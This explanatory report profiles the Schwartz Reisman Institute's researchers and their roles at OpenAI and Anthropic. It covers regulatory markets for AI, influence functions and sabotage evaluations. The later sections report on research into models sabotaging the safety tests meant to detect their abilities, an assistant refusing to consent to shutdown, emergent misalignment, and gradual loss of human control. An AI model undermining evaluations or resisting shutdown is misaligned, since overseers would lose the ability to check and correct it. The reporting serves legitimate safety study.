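# The Schwartz Reisman Institute's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

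## The institute, its people and their roles at AI companies

The Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society (SRI) is a research institute at the University of Toronto, founded in 2019. Its researchers study how powerful technologies, especially artificial intelligence, affect society and how to govern them. Its first director, the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield, advised OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on policy while she ran the institute. Two computer scientists, Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud, took over her professorial chair in 2024. Both were working with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, when SRI appointed them.

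OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of the work linking SRI's people to these companies concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend and value. Some of these people also advise governments on AI, so it matters who at SRI has worked for a lab, when, and in what capacity.

### The 2019 gift

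SRI owes its existence and name to Gerald Schwartz, who then ran the private equity firm Onex, and his wife, Heather Reisman, who then ran the bookseller Indigo. Their $100 million gift to the university, which BNN Bloomberg reported in *Gerry Schwartz, Heather Reisman donate $100M to AI research* (2019), was the largest it had ever received.

According to the University of Toronto, the gift was to support the launch of SRI and help construct the Schwartz Reisman Innovation Centre, a 750,000-square-foot complex for AI scientists, biomedical experts and startups. The size of the gift is therefore not a measure of SRI's own budget. The centre was meant to speed up innovation, while SRI's mission was to examine the ethical and social consequences of innovation. SRI launched in June 2019, five months before the centre's ground-breaking, which the university described in *University breaks ground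 on the Schwartz Reisman Innovation Centre*.

The institute has since grown into a network of more than 180 researchers in 20 disciplines, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Our Community*. AI safety is one of many subjects they study, and the researchers listed include a historian of Greek theatre, a specialist in liver transplantation and several scholars of labour and surveillance.

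### Who does what at SRI

According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's strategic plan for 2021–2024, the university's president appoints a Council of Deans, which meets twice a year. The council approves the institute's strategy and budget and advises on major partnerships and fundraising.

The director leads the institute, below the council. Hadfield took the job in the summer of 2019, as Canadian Healthcare Technology reported in *Schwartz Reisman Institute appoints inaugural director* (2019). She stepped down in December 2023, and Kelly Lyons, a professor in the Faculty of Information, filled in for six months. David Lie, a computer security researcher, began a four-year term on 1 July 2024. Executive director Monique Crichlow oversees operations and partnerships alongside him.

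The Schwartz Reisman Chair is a separate post, a five-year professorial appointment whose holder keeps a place in a university department. In the University of Toronto's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute*, Lie said the chairs have vital roles in driving SRI's research agenda and sharing its findings with the world. Duvenaud's CV lists the chair as an award of 500,000 Canadian dollars, less than the $750,000 he received in 2021 for another chair from CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation.

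People outside the institute easily confuse the posts of director and chair. When Lie and Duvenaud joined a Canadian government advisory group on safe and secure AI, The Logic, a Canadian business publication, called them "two of the directors" of SRI, but only Lie is a director. Hadfield had been both director and chair, which gave her a degree of control over the institute that no one has had since. In 2024 SRI divided her position among three people, with Lie as director and Grosse and Duvenaud each holding a chair.

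Research leads, as well as the holders of the two chairs, have a say over what SRI works on. They run interdisciplinary projects, mentor other researchers and help to shape the institute's programme, according to SRI's *Eight research leads drive SRI's mission forward with new projects*. The first group, which included Lie, was to draw up the research agenda with Hadfield. The eight leads for 2025–26 come from computer science, law, psychology, philosophy, English and media studies.

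Faculty affiliates have a much looser connection to SRI. They are professors who are formally associated with the institute but work elsewhere, usually in a University of Toronto department and sometimes at another university. SRI now lists Hadfield, who moved to Johns Hopkins University in 2024, as an affiliate.

Most members of the Advisory Board come from outside the university. They recommend strategy but cannot approve it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Advisory Board* lists eight members for 2024–26, including the donor Reisman and Robert Prichard, a former president of the university and a director of Onex.

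### Three kinds of tie to a lab

Hadfield, Grosse and Duvenaud had quite different arrangements with their companies, both in what they gave and in what they received.

Hadfield advised OpenAI on policy from outside the company, and her main job throughout was at a university. Her CV lists the OpenAI role, Senior Policy Advisor, under "Other positions held", along with her seat on LegalZoom's legal advisory council and her working groups at the World Economic Forum. An adviser in this position gives the company her judgement and, intentionally or not, some of her university's reputation. In return, she gets a hearing from people who make decisions at the lab. This was useful to Hadfield, who was promoting her own proposal for regulatory markets, in which companies would have to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. The company can ignore such an adviser's recommendations, and she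 does not depend on the company for her career.

On his homepage, Grosse describes himself as both a Schwartz Reisman Chair and a Member of Technical Staff on Anthropic's Alignment Science Team. He does research for the company and has the chance to work on a frontier lab's models from the inside, which few professors have. He divides his time between Toronto and Silicon Valley, according to the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us* (2026).

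Grosse's work at Anthropic is hard to separate from his work as a Schwartz Reisman Chair. At Anthropic he studies training data attribution, which means working out which training examples caused a given behaviour in a model. The University of Toronto describes his contribution to AI safety in that role in nearly the same terms. When he took the chair, Grosse told the university that academia was a good place for research "that might not be directly on a company's critical path". That is a reasonable case for holding both jobs, though it would be stronger if their subjects were clearly different. His homepage does list questions beyond attribution, such as how to remove dangerous information from a trained model.

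Duvenaud's arrangement was the most demanding of the three while it lasted. He joined Anthropic as a team lead, and he writes in his CV that his team of five built evaluations to meet commitments in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published promises about tests and safeguards for more capable models. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Who We Are* calls this period an "extended sabbatical", and unlike Grosse's post, it had an end date. A professor on leave gives a company most of his working time and takes on responsibility for things the company has promised to deliver. He comes back knowing how a lab makes its decisions, and perhaps with loyalties to his colleagues there.

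When SRI announced the appointments of Grosse and Duvenaud in *David Lie appointed Director of SRI* (2024), it publicly disclosed that they were "both currently working with Anthropic."

### Roles and dates

| Person | Organisation | Role | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillian Hadfield | OpenAI | Senior policy adviser | 2018–2023 |
| Gillian Hadfield | SRI | Director | 2019–December 2023 |
| Gillian Hadfield | SRI | Schwartz Reisman Chair | 2019–June 2024 |
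| Gillian Hadfield | SRI | Faculty affiliate | Still listed in November 2026 |
| David Duvenaud | SRI | Faculty affiliate | 2020–2023 |
| David Duvenaud | Anthropic | Team lead, alignment evaluations | June 2023–October 2024 |
| David Duvenaud | SRI | Schwartz Reisman Chair | July 2024–2029 |
| Roger Grosse | Anthropic | Member of technical staff | By June 2024; still listed in August 2026 |
| Roger Grosse | SRI | Schwartz Reisman Chair | July 2024–2029 |

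Hadfield's CV dates the start of her work for OpenAI to 2018, while Johns Hopkins University's *Gillian K. Hadfield* gives 2019. Her own date is the better guide, since she repeats it in the biography on her website. If she began in 2018, she was already advising OpenAI when the University of Toronto chose her to lead SRI. If she began in 2019, either job could have come first, since both started that year. Some out-of-date biographies still describe the OpenAI role as current.

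The homepage gives no start date for Grosse at Anthropic. He was there by June 2024, when the university announced his chair, and he may well have started earlier.

Going by Hadfield's dates, all three had a company role before they took up a leading post at SRI. Duvenaud had already been an affiliate of the institute for about three years when he went to Anthropic, and he took up the chair after that.

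The overlaps differ in length. Hadfield advised OpenAI for most or all of her four and a half years as director. Duvenaud had held his chair for only about four months when he left Anthropic. Grosse has held both of his posts for more than two years, and his term as chair runs until 2029. Hadfield had the most power over the institute but the lightest commitment to a lab. Duvenaud, who had managed a team inside Anthropic, shares control of SRI's agenda with another chair, a director and eight research leads.

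Duvenaud has left Anthropic and now advises Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to work on safer AI. From June 2025 to March 2026 he also advised Workshop Labs, a startup that the AI company Thinking Machines later bought.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sat on SRI's first Advisory Board with Bengio and nine others, according to the institute's announcement. He is not among the board's members for 2024–26. SRI's strategic plan for 2021–2024 had called for "key industry leaders" on the board.

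### Ties to other companies

Google appears more often among these roles than either OpenAI or Anthropic. Hadfield is a part-time visiting researcher in its Paradigms of Intelligence group and remains an SRI affiliate, and Duvenaud was a visiting researcher at Google Brain in Toronto from 2020 to 2022. He also advised Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models, from January 2021 to June 2023, when he left for Anthropic.

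The Advisory Board for 2024–26 also had links to Google. Marian Croak was a vice president there while she served on the board. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had worked until 2023 at an Alberta office of DeepMind, which Google owns. Another member, Geoffrey Hinton, is the Toronto computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his research on neural networks. He was a vice president at Google until 2023, and since leaving he has spent much of his time warning the public about the dangers of AI. By April 2026 SRI listed him as its Strategic Advisor. The foundation Good Ventures has given US$700,000 to support his advocacy, which is based at SRI.

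Most of these ties are looser than Grosse's and Duvenaud's ties to Anthropic. A board member advises a few times a year at most, and Hinton's time at Google ended before that board's term began. In 2026, SRI replaced the board and added a Scientific Advisory Committee, with members from AI research, law, philosophy, public policy and industry, according to the institute's *What's Happening*.

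## Gillian Hadfield's advice to OpenAI and the proposal for regulatory markets

The clearest evidence of Hadfield's work as an adviser to OpenAI comes from her talks and joint papers. Her CV gives only a title and dates for the role, with no reason for its end in 2023, but it also lists four talks at the company. The first three, in March 2018, August 2019 and November 2019, were about normativity (how members of a group learn, follow and enforce shared rules) and what it means for AI. Only the fourth, "Regulating AI" in December 2021, had regulation in its title.

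So Hadfield, OpenAI's policy adviser, talked to its staff largely about social science. She also gave the March 2018 talk at Google DeepMind that month, and gave the August 2019 talk there a month before she gave it at OpenAI.

### Papers with OpenAI staff

Hadfield wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) with Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, both then at OpenAI. They argue that competition pushes AI developers to move faster and take less care than they would like. A developer that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors, so all of them can take risks that none would have chosen. The three propose ways to make cooperation more likely, such as joint work on shared research problems and more outside oversight.

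In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Hadfield, Brundage and many co-authors argued that published ethical principles were not enough, because outsiders could not check whether developers followed them. They proposed checks such as third-party audits and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

In 2022, OpenAI published a research agenda by Hadfield, Pamela Mishkin and three others on the economic effects of models that write computer code. They propose what researchers should measure, such as effects on productivity and employment.

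Hadfield and 23 co-authors, some of them at OpenAI, wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argue that the most capable models could develop dangerous abilities unexpectedly, and that self-regulation by companies is unlikely to be enough. They call for safety standards, for registration and reporting so that governments can see what developers are doing, and for enforcement powers, possibly including licences.

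Apart from the 2022 agenda, these papers all concern whether anyone can trust a company that is racing its competitors. Their proposals rely increasingly on people outside the companies, moving from cooperation to audits to government enforcement. OpenAI employees coauthored the papers, so the move towards regulation may have come from them rather than from Hadfield.

### How a regulatory market works

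Hadfield and Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, developed a scheme for overseeing AI companies and first released it in December 2019. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) lists OpenAI as Clark's affiliation and as one of Hadfield's, alongside SRI and two other research centres. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) developed the scheme further, and the law journal *Jurimetrics* published that version in 2026.

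Hadfield and Clark begin by arguing that legislators and regulators struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones, and that AI changes faster than they can revise their rules. Governments therefore leave the detail to standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where most of the experts on technical committees work for the companies that will adopt the standards. Hadfield and Clark think this is fine for screw threads, where little is at stake for the public, but they want democratically accountable bodies to settle questions such as what counts as discrimination by a hiring system. ISO also charges for its standards, and the pair paid about $2,500 for fourteen of them while preparing the paper, on condition that they didn't share them.

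A regulatory market is meant to fix both weaknesses. Using self-driving cars as an example, it would work like this:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate, or a principle, such as keeping public confidence in road safety.
2. Private regulators, which can be companies or non-profits, apply for licences. Each must show that its method achieves the outcome. One might run machine learning on data from the cars to find risky driving behaviour.
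3. The government requires every self-driving car company to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The company can choose its regulator and switch to another. The regulator sets requirements, monitors the company and can fine it.
4. The government checks the results, for instance by tracking whether one regulator's clients have too many accidents. It can then suspend or revoke that regulator's licence, or attach conditions to it.

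Private regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because they all have to meet the outcomes the government sets to keep their licences. A regulator that finds a cheaper way of meeting them wins customers, so investors have a reason to fund better methods of oversight. Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments could develop such methods themselves, even if they hired the engineers.

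The scheme differs from self-regulation because the government sets the goals. It also differs from performance-based regulation, in which the government sets the goals but each company decides how to meet them, because an independent regulator determines the methods.

Hadfield and Clark also think the scheme could work across borders without a treaty. They imagine seven private regulators that check facial recognition systems for fairness between demographic groups. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the results and one uses jury-like panels. In their example, Canada licenses all seven, Japan rejects the one that uses panels and the United Arab Emirates rejects the three that audit training data. A company that hires one of the statistical testers can then sell in all three countries, although each country may still set its own targets.

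### What it takes to keep a private regulator honest

A private regulator earns its money from the companies it regulates, so it has a reason to go easy on them. The scheme relies on the threat of losing the licence to outweigh that temptation.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a regulator can earn an extra $2 million by being lenient, and that its licence is worth $20 million in future profits. If *p* is the chance that the government detects the leniency and revokes the licence, the expected cost of leniency is *p* × $20 million. The threat of revocation therefore outweighs the $2 million gain only if *p* is above 10%.

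It is hard to make the chance of losing a licence high enough to deter leniency. Suppose the government audits half of the regulators, an audit exposes a lenient one 40% of the time, and officials revoke the licence in half of the cases they find. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. At that level a regulator would, on average, neither gain nor lose by being lenient, and any cut to the audit budget would make leniency profitable.

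Collusion lowers the odds further. If all the regulators are lenient with their clients, none looks bad by comparison and none has a reason to report the others. The government would also hesitate to revoke every licence, since companies would then have no regulator to buy from.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that regulators might collude with each other or help their clients cheat. To reduce these risks, they suggest competition law, limits on market share and rules that make it easier for companies to switch regulators. They also expect regulators to watch for cheating by rivals, who would otherwise take their customers. They point out that a government might only need to supervise five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

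These are reasonable answers for an industry with many companies, but frontier AI has few. Hadfield and Clark say competition between regulators would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies were developing a type of AI. They hope a global market would provide the necessary scale, but that would help less at the frontier, because the same few labs sell their models around the world.

Weak measures of success are an even bigger problem. Car accidents are common enough that accident figures should eventually reveal a lenient regulator. But Hadfield and Clark's main example for frontier AI is red teaming to stop people from using models to make biological weapons. A year without an attack could mean that the testing was good, or that nobody tried. They propose that an expert group decide whether a red-teaming company's work "warrants high confidence" that a model is safe from this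 kind of misuse, and refine its criteria over time. Because the group couldn't observe the outcome itself, it would have to assess the tests, which would take much of the technical expertise whose absence from government was a reason for the scheme. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still have to recruit such experts.

Hadfield and Clark discuss two discouraging precedents for private oversight. Credit rating agencies, which were protected from liability and had no formal government oversight, misjudged risky investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Before the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, US aviation authorities relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own systems and had too little money to supervise it properly. They conclude that regulatory markets need well-funded public oversight, and that the model "cannot fix a lack of political will". Their earlier paper also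 describes private certifiers of medical devices and the approved regulators of legal services in the United Kingdom, which are more hopeful cases.

### An older idea applied to AI

Hadfield proposed regulatory markets for AI while she was advising OpenAI, but the idea is older. The affiliations on the 2019 paper could give the wrong impression that she came up with it at the company.

According to her CV, Hadfield gave a talk called "Superregulation: Competitive Approved Private Regulators" at the University of Chicago in October 2016. She gave it at four more venues in 2017, before she started at OpenAI. Hadfield and Clark trace the model to her 2017 book *Rules for a Flat World*. Her interest in private alternatives to state-made law goes back to at least 2001, when she published an article called "Privatizing Commercial Law".

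At OpenAI, Hadfield gained a co-author, Clark, who knew AI companies from the inside, and AI problems to which she could apply the idea of regulatory markets. Their first paper works through attacks that fool the AI in commercial drones, and the later one adds the red-teaming example.

Clark's part in the proposal deserves some scrutiny because he has worked throughout for companies that it would regulate. The proposal is more than lobbying for the industry, since it would reduce the labs' control in some ways by moving at least some safety testing to independent firms that answer to governments. But a lab wouldn't have much reason to fear it, because it would choose its own regulator and might avoid detailed rules from a government agency.

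### From the papers to California law

SRI hosted 33 experts at a workshop on the proposal in April 2024, which it describes in *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* Hadfield had stepped down as director by then. Since 2025 she has been a senior adviser to Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, California state senator Jerry McNerney's bill on private verification of AI.

The first version, in March 2025, let California's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Companies could choose whether to take part. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the company could use its certificate as a defence against a lawsuit, unless the misconduct was intentional.

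The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), harshly criticized this. In its example, a company notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family would have had no claim against the company or the developer. The committee's staff also warned of a race to the bottom, in which certifiers lower their standards to attract clients. Under the bill, certifiers would have audited their own independence from the industry.

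Fathom told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations likely to qualify as certifiers, which gave it an interest of its own in the bill. The bill's other supporters at this stage were 21 individuals, including academics. Business groups opposed it, and so did consumer lawyers and children's advocates, mainly because of the protection from lawsuits. McNerney agreed to weaken that protection to a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a victim could challenge with evidence.

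By July 2026 the bill no longer included the presumption of due care. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the new version would have created a seven-member state commission to write safety standards, which "independent verification organizations" would then apply. Supporters now included the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, and Mothers Against Media Addiction, and the remaining opponents were business groups. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that seven people could not know enough to set standards for everything from healthcare to transport. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that different rules in each state would make compliance harder without making AI clearly safer. It had earlier urged California to rely on bodies such as ISO, an approach that Hadfield and Clark reject.

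Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, without the commission. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide how organisations can qualify as verifiers and how they can lose that status. CIO Dive reported that Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which sets up a registry of AI auditors.

| | Hadfield and Clark's proposal | SB 813 in March 2025 | SB 813 as signed |
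|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines success? | Government | Certifiers, in plans the attorney general assesses | Verifiers propose their own measures and methods |
| Must companies take part? | Yes | No | No |
| What does a company gain? | Permission to operate | A defence against most injury and damage claims | An audit that a court may consider as evidence |
| Who can remove a private regulator? | Government, for failing to achieve outcomes | Attorney general, on listed grounds | State agency, under procedures still to come |

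California has therefore adopted the idea of state-approved private verifiers without most of the features that were supposed to make it work. The law sets no safety outcome and explicitly does not require any company to hire a verifier. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary. Legal protection might have persuaded companies to volunteer. In *Private Governance*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Hadfield and Fathom's Andrew Freedman, the host thought that uncertainty about liability would lead many companies to opt in. With legal protection gone, the main attraction is probably the trust of customers and government buyers.

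Hadfield doesn't seem to think voluntary arrangements are enough. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman write that private governance cannot do what only governments can. Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) gives three examples of the legal machinery that AI requires: regulatory markets, registration of frontier models, and registration of autonomous AI agents.

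The law does address one of the temptations in the original scheme: a verifier can charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the payment can't depend on the result. A verifier can still depend on a company's money in other ways. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes an investigation of an OpenAI security incident by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which the company provided for free. An investigator with less money than a lab may have little choice but to accept such help.

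Other 2026 bills go further than California's law. A draft federal bill described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Great American AI Act, is closer to what Hadfield and Clark proposed. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed verifier twice a year, and a federal centre could revoke the verifier's licence. However, the verifier would mainly check whether the developer complies with the act and has adequate safety policies, and the government would not set measurable outcomes for the verifier to achieve. Illinois legislators passed a bill requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, and as of July the governor had signalled that he would sign it. Ohio had a proposal for independent verification organisations, and Connecticut had a pilot programme.

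Anthropic published its own policy framework in June 2026. Like the scheme Clark helped devise, it would make independent evaluation compulsory for developers of advanced AI, and it suggests exploring licences for evaluators. But it proposes government or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend financially on any one developer, whereas Hadfield and Clark would have each company pay the regulator it chooses.

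## Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud at Anthropic

Grosse and Duvenaud, unlike Hadfield, did technical research for their company. Grosse traces a model's behaviour to its training data. Duvenaud studied whether models could undermine safety checks, and became concerned about slow changes to society that those checks don't cover.

### Tracing behaviour to training data

When a language model does something surprising, its developers often can't tell why. For example, an AI assistant that objects when a user tries to shut it down may be imitating science fiction from its training data, or doing something closer to planning. Training data attribution could help tell these apart by finding the texts that made the objection more likely.

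Influence functions, a statistical technique from the 1970s, use the finished model to estimate how much a training text affected it. Measuring the effect directly would require training the model again without that text and comparing the results, which is impractical for millions of texts.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues made influence functions work on large language models. The paper came out under Anthropic's name in August 2023, almost a year before Grosse became a Schwartz Reisman Chair. Its three lead researchers, Grosse, Juhan Bae and Cem Anil, listed affiliations with the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, a Toronto AI research centre.

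### How an influence score works

The score for a training example combines three things:

- The query gradient shows how a small change to each of the model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training) would affect its error on the answer under investigation.
- The training gradient shows the same for its error on one training example.
- The curvature matrix shows how sharply the error on the whole training set rises as the parameters move away from their trained values.

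The formula is:

influence = query gradient × inverse of the curvature matrix × training gradient

A positive score means that an extra copy of the example would make the answer more likely. Without the matrix, the formula would be a dot product, which measures how far the two gradients point the same way. The matrix corrects for some parameters being harder to change than others. Where the curvature is high, the rest of the training data tightly constrains a parameter, so one more example barely changes it.

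A model might have only two parameters, with a curvature of 4 for the first and 1 for the second, and a query gradient of (2, 1).

| Training example | Gradient | Dot product | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 2×1 + 1×1 = 3 | (2×1)/4 + (1×1)/1 = 1.5 |
| B | (2, 0) | 2×2 + 1×0 = 4 | (2×2)/4 + (1×0)/1 = 1 |

B has the highest dot product, but A has the highest influence score. B pushes only on the first parameter, which is hard to move, so dividing by 4 shrinks its score from 4 to 1. A also pushes on the second parameter, which moves easily.

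The inverse is easy to compute here because the matrix has only two non-zero entries. In a real model, the matrix has a row and a column for every parameter. The largest model in the paper has 52 billion parameters, so its matrix would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. Earlier researchers avoided building the matrix by repeatedly refining an estimate of the answer, but this could take thousands of steps per query, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

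In large networks, the inverse may also not exist. Many different parameter settings can fit the training data equally well, so the curvature in some directions is zero, and the formula would divide by zero. Grosse and colleagues therefore used a version of the matrix with no negative curvature and added a small constant in every direction. The score now estimates the effect of nudging the finished model towards an example while penalising large changes, rather than the effect of retraining the model from scratch.

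To approximate the inverse, they used a method called EK-FAC. It builds on one that Grosse and James Martens had published in 2015 to speed up training, so an important part of this work came from Grosse's earlier research. It works like this:

1. Ignore interactions between the network's layers, so that each layer has its own smaller matrix.
2. Approximate each layer's matrix by combining two much smaller ones, which describe the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix has a trillion entries and the small ones have a million each.
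3. Use the small matrices to find a set of directions, and measure the curvature along each one.
4. Divide by those curvatures, just as the two-parameter example divides by 4 and 1.

The researchers still had to compute the training gradients. Doing this for the whole training set would have taken as much computation as training the model, and each new query would have required another pass. One shortcut was to search for texts that shared words with the query and score only the top 10,000. But this would miss texts related in meaning but not in wording, including some of the most interesting ones. For most experiments, the researchers compressed the query gradients so they could handle many queries in one pass, and scanned at least 10 million unfiltered passages.

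### What the 2023 study found

The four models had 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Until then, the largest models anyone had studied with influence functions had 300 million. All four were research models, distinct from the ones behind Claude. The findings are more than three years old.

The clearest result was that larger models drew on texts with similar meanings, while small ones drew on texts with similar words. In one query, an assistant refused to consent to being shut down, saying it would prefer to "continue existing and learning". For the smallest model, the most influential passages included one about Anglican bishops in colonial America that contained the word "existing". For the largest, they included a scene with Hal, the computer in a science fiction novel, and a story about a man near death in the desert.

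Grosse and colleagues took this as evidence that models that talk this way are imitating characters from their training data rather than doing sophisticated planning. That is plausible for these models, but the method covered only pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a mass of general text. It can help explain how the refusal became a possible response, but not why an assistant gave that response after further training on human preferences.

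Influence was also spread across many passages. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of total positive influence, depending on the query. The researchers concluded that typical answers did not come from memorising a handful of texts.

Surprisingly often, a passage had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. For example, a text that names George Washington and then calls him the first president would do little to help a model complete the sentence "The first president was".

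### Later work on attribution

Other researchers have since questioned how reliable these scores are. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed errors in approximating the inverse and uncertainty about whether training had converged. Their most fundamental objection was that a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily produce a matching change in its behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) credits EK-FAC with making it possible to trace the behaviour of large models, but cites several studies in which the scores only weakly predicted the actual effects of changing the data.

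Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts, poses further difficulties. In the experiments in *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), attribution methods picked out the relevant training steps at more than four times the rate of chance, but so did a control that ignored the behaviour being traced and used only the size of the gradients. The methods found the steps at which the model changed, which is much less useful than finding the attempts that taught it the behaviour.

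Some newer methods try to fix the weaknesses of influence functions. Grosse co-authored *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) with Mlodozeniec, Reid and others. Training twice on the same data can produce two different models, so the paper's method predicts how the data affects the whole range of possible results. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* (2026) avoids inverting the Hessian, though only for models of up to about 3 billion parameters. *Concept Influence* (2026) asks which data caused a general behaviour instead of a particular piece of text, and reports that simple approximations run more than 20 times faster than gradient-based methods with competitive results.

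The choice of attribution method can affect the result. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their preferred claim about the data. This is a good reason for people outside the labs to check attribution results, but they need the model and its training data, and labs usually keep both private. The tools are improving for models whose developers release both. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a free software library that runs attribution methods on very large models.

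Grosse's plans address some of the gaps in the 2023 paper. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Roger Grosse*, his fellowship project aims to work out what a stage of training has changed in a model, and to find or limit the probability of rare behaviours such as "executing malign plans". According to *Roger Grosse*, a page from the research training programme MATS, he also supervises trainees in Toronto who use attribution to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly much more widely.

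His recent work for Anthropic is harder to trace. As of July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists no paper on influence functions after the one from August 2023. He may have published elsewhere, or the company may be using the work internally.

### Duvenaud's evaluations

Duvenaud's job was closer to Anthropic's immediate needs. The evaluations his team built for the Responsible Scaling Policy dealt with what he calls "evaluation integrity" in his CV. A model with dangerous abilities might interfere with the tests meant to detect them and pass, so the team had to provide evidence that this hadn't happened.

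Grosse contributed to the resulting paper, *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (October 2024). It found that basic oversight seemed sufficient for the models of the time but probably wouldn't be for much more capable ones.

Duvenaud discussed the project in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's article *Safeguarding the future*. He said most people were fairly sure that sabotage wasn't a serious concern with current models, but that it was hard to prove that something is impossible. The work had also drawn his attention to "slow-rolling major changes" that don't look like a sudden catastrophe. The article gives job losses, increased surveillance and changes in people's social behaviour as examples. Duvenaud pointed out that most companies' policies don't commit them to preventing such changes if they happen gradually and legally.

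He thought few people appreciated "how narrow the formal safety efforts of these companies are" compared with the changes the companies themselves expect. He conceded that it wasn't clear what companies could do about such risks. A lab that holds back a model after it fails a safety test still can't stop employers from replacing their staff with a competitor's model.

### Gradual disempowerment

Three months after Duvenaud left Anthropic, he and five co-authors published a paper about changes of this kind. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. None of the six listed a frontier lab as an affiliation. Duvenaud's remarks suggest that his time at Anthropic pushed him towards the subject, but Jan Kulveit and Raymond Douglas were the lead authors, so the paper isn't simply a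 product of his experience there.

The argument starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Businesses produce what people want because people earn money and spend it. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even dictators have a reason to avoid provoking everyone at once. Harmful ideologies have tended to die out when they ruined the communities that held them.

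If AI can do all of this work more cheaply, these pressures weaken. A company that insists on human decisions may lose out to one that doesn't, and governments may fear falling behind rival countries. People could still vote and shop, but they would have less leverage and eventually less money. At first they might be richer than ever, even as their share of economic power shrank. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy, and they would struggle to meet basic needs. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems, which is much of what labs mean by safety, would not be enough.

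One objection is that different parts of society can correct each other. If wages collapse, a government can tax AI companies and give the money to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this only shifts the burden onto the state. Citizens would depend on the government for their income, while the government would no longer depend on their work or taxes. They compare this to governments funded by oil revenue, which have less need to listen to their people. AI companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

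The reply shows that redistribution would be fragile, but not that it would fail. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil, and it has remained one. Whether redistribution fails may therefore depend largely on how strong a country's institutions are before its people lose their economic leverage. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind take uninterrupted technological progress for granted. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require sudden leaps in AI, but it does require AI to keep improving until it can replace people in almost every role.

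They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this outcome, but they suggest measuring it, for instance by tracking AI's share of GDP or the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Duvenaud now works mainly on how to keep states and institutions aligned with human interests once AI can match people's abilities, according to MATS's *David Duvenaud*.

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

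Duvenaud worked with Anthropic staff again on *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or lead them to make judgements or take actions that didn't reflect their own values. They didn't count losing a skill in itself, because by their definition someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered.

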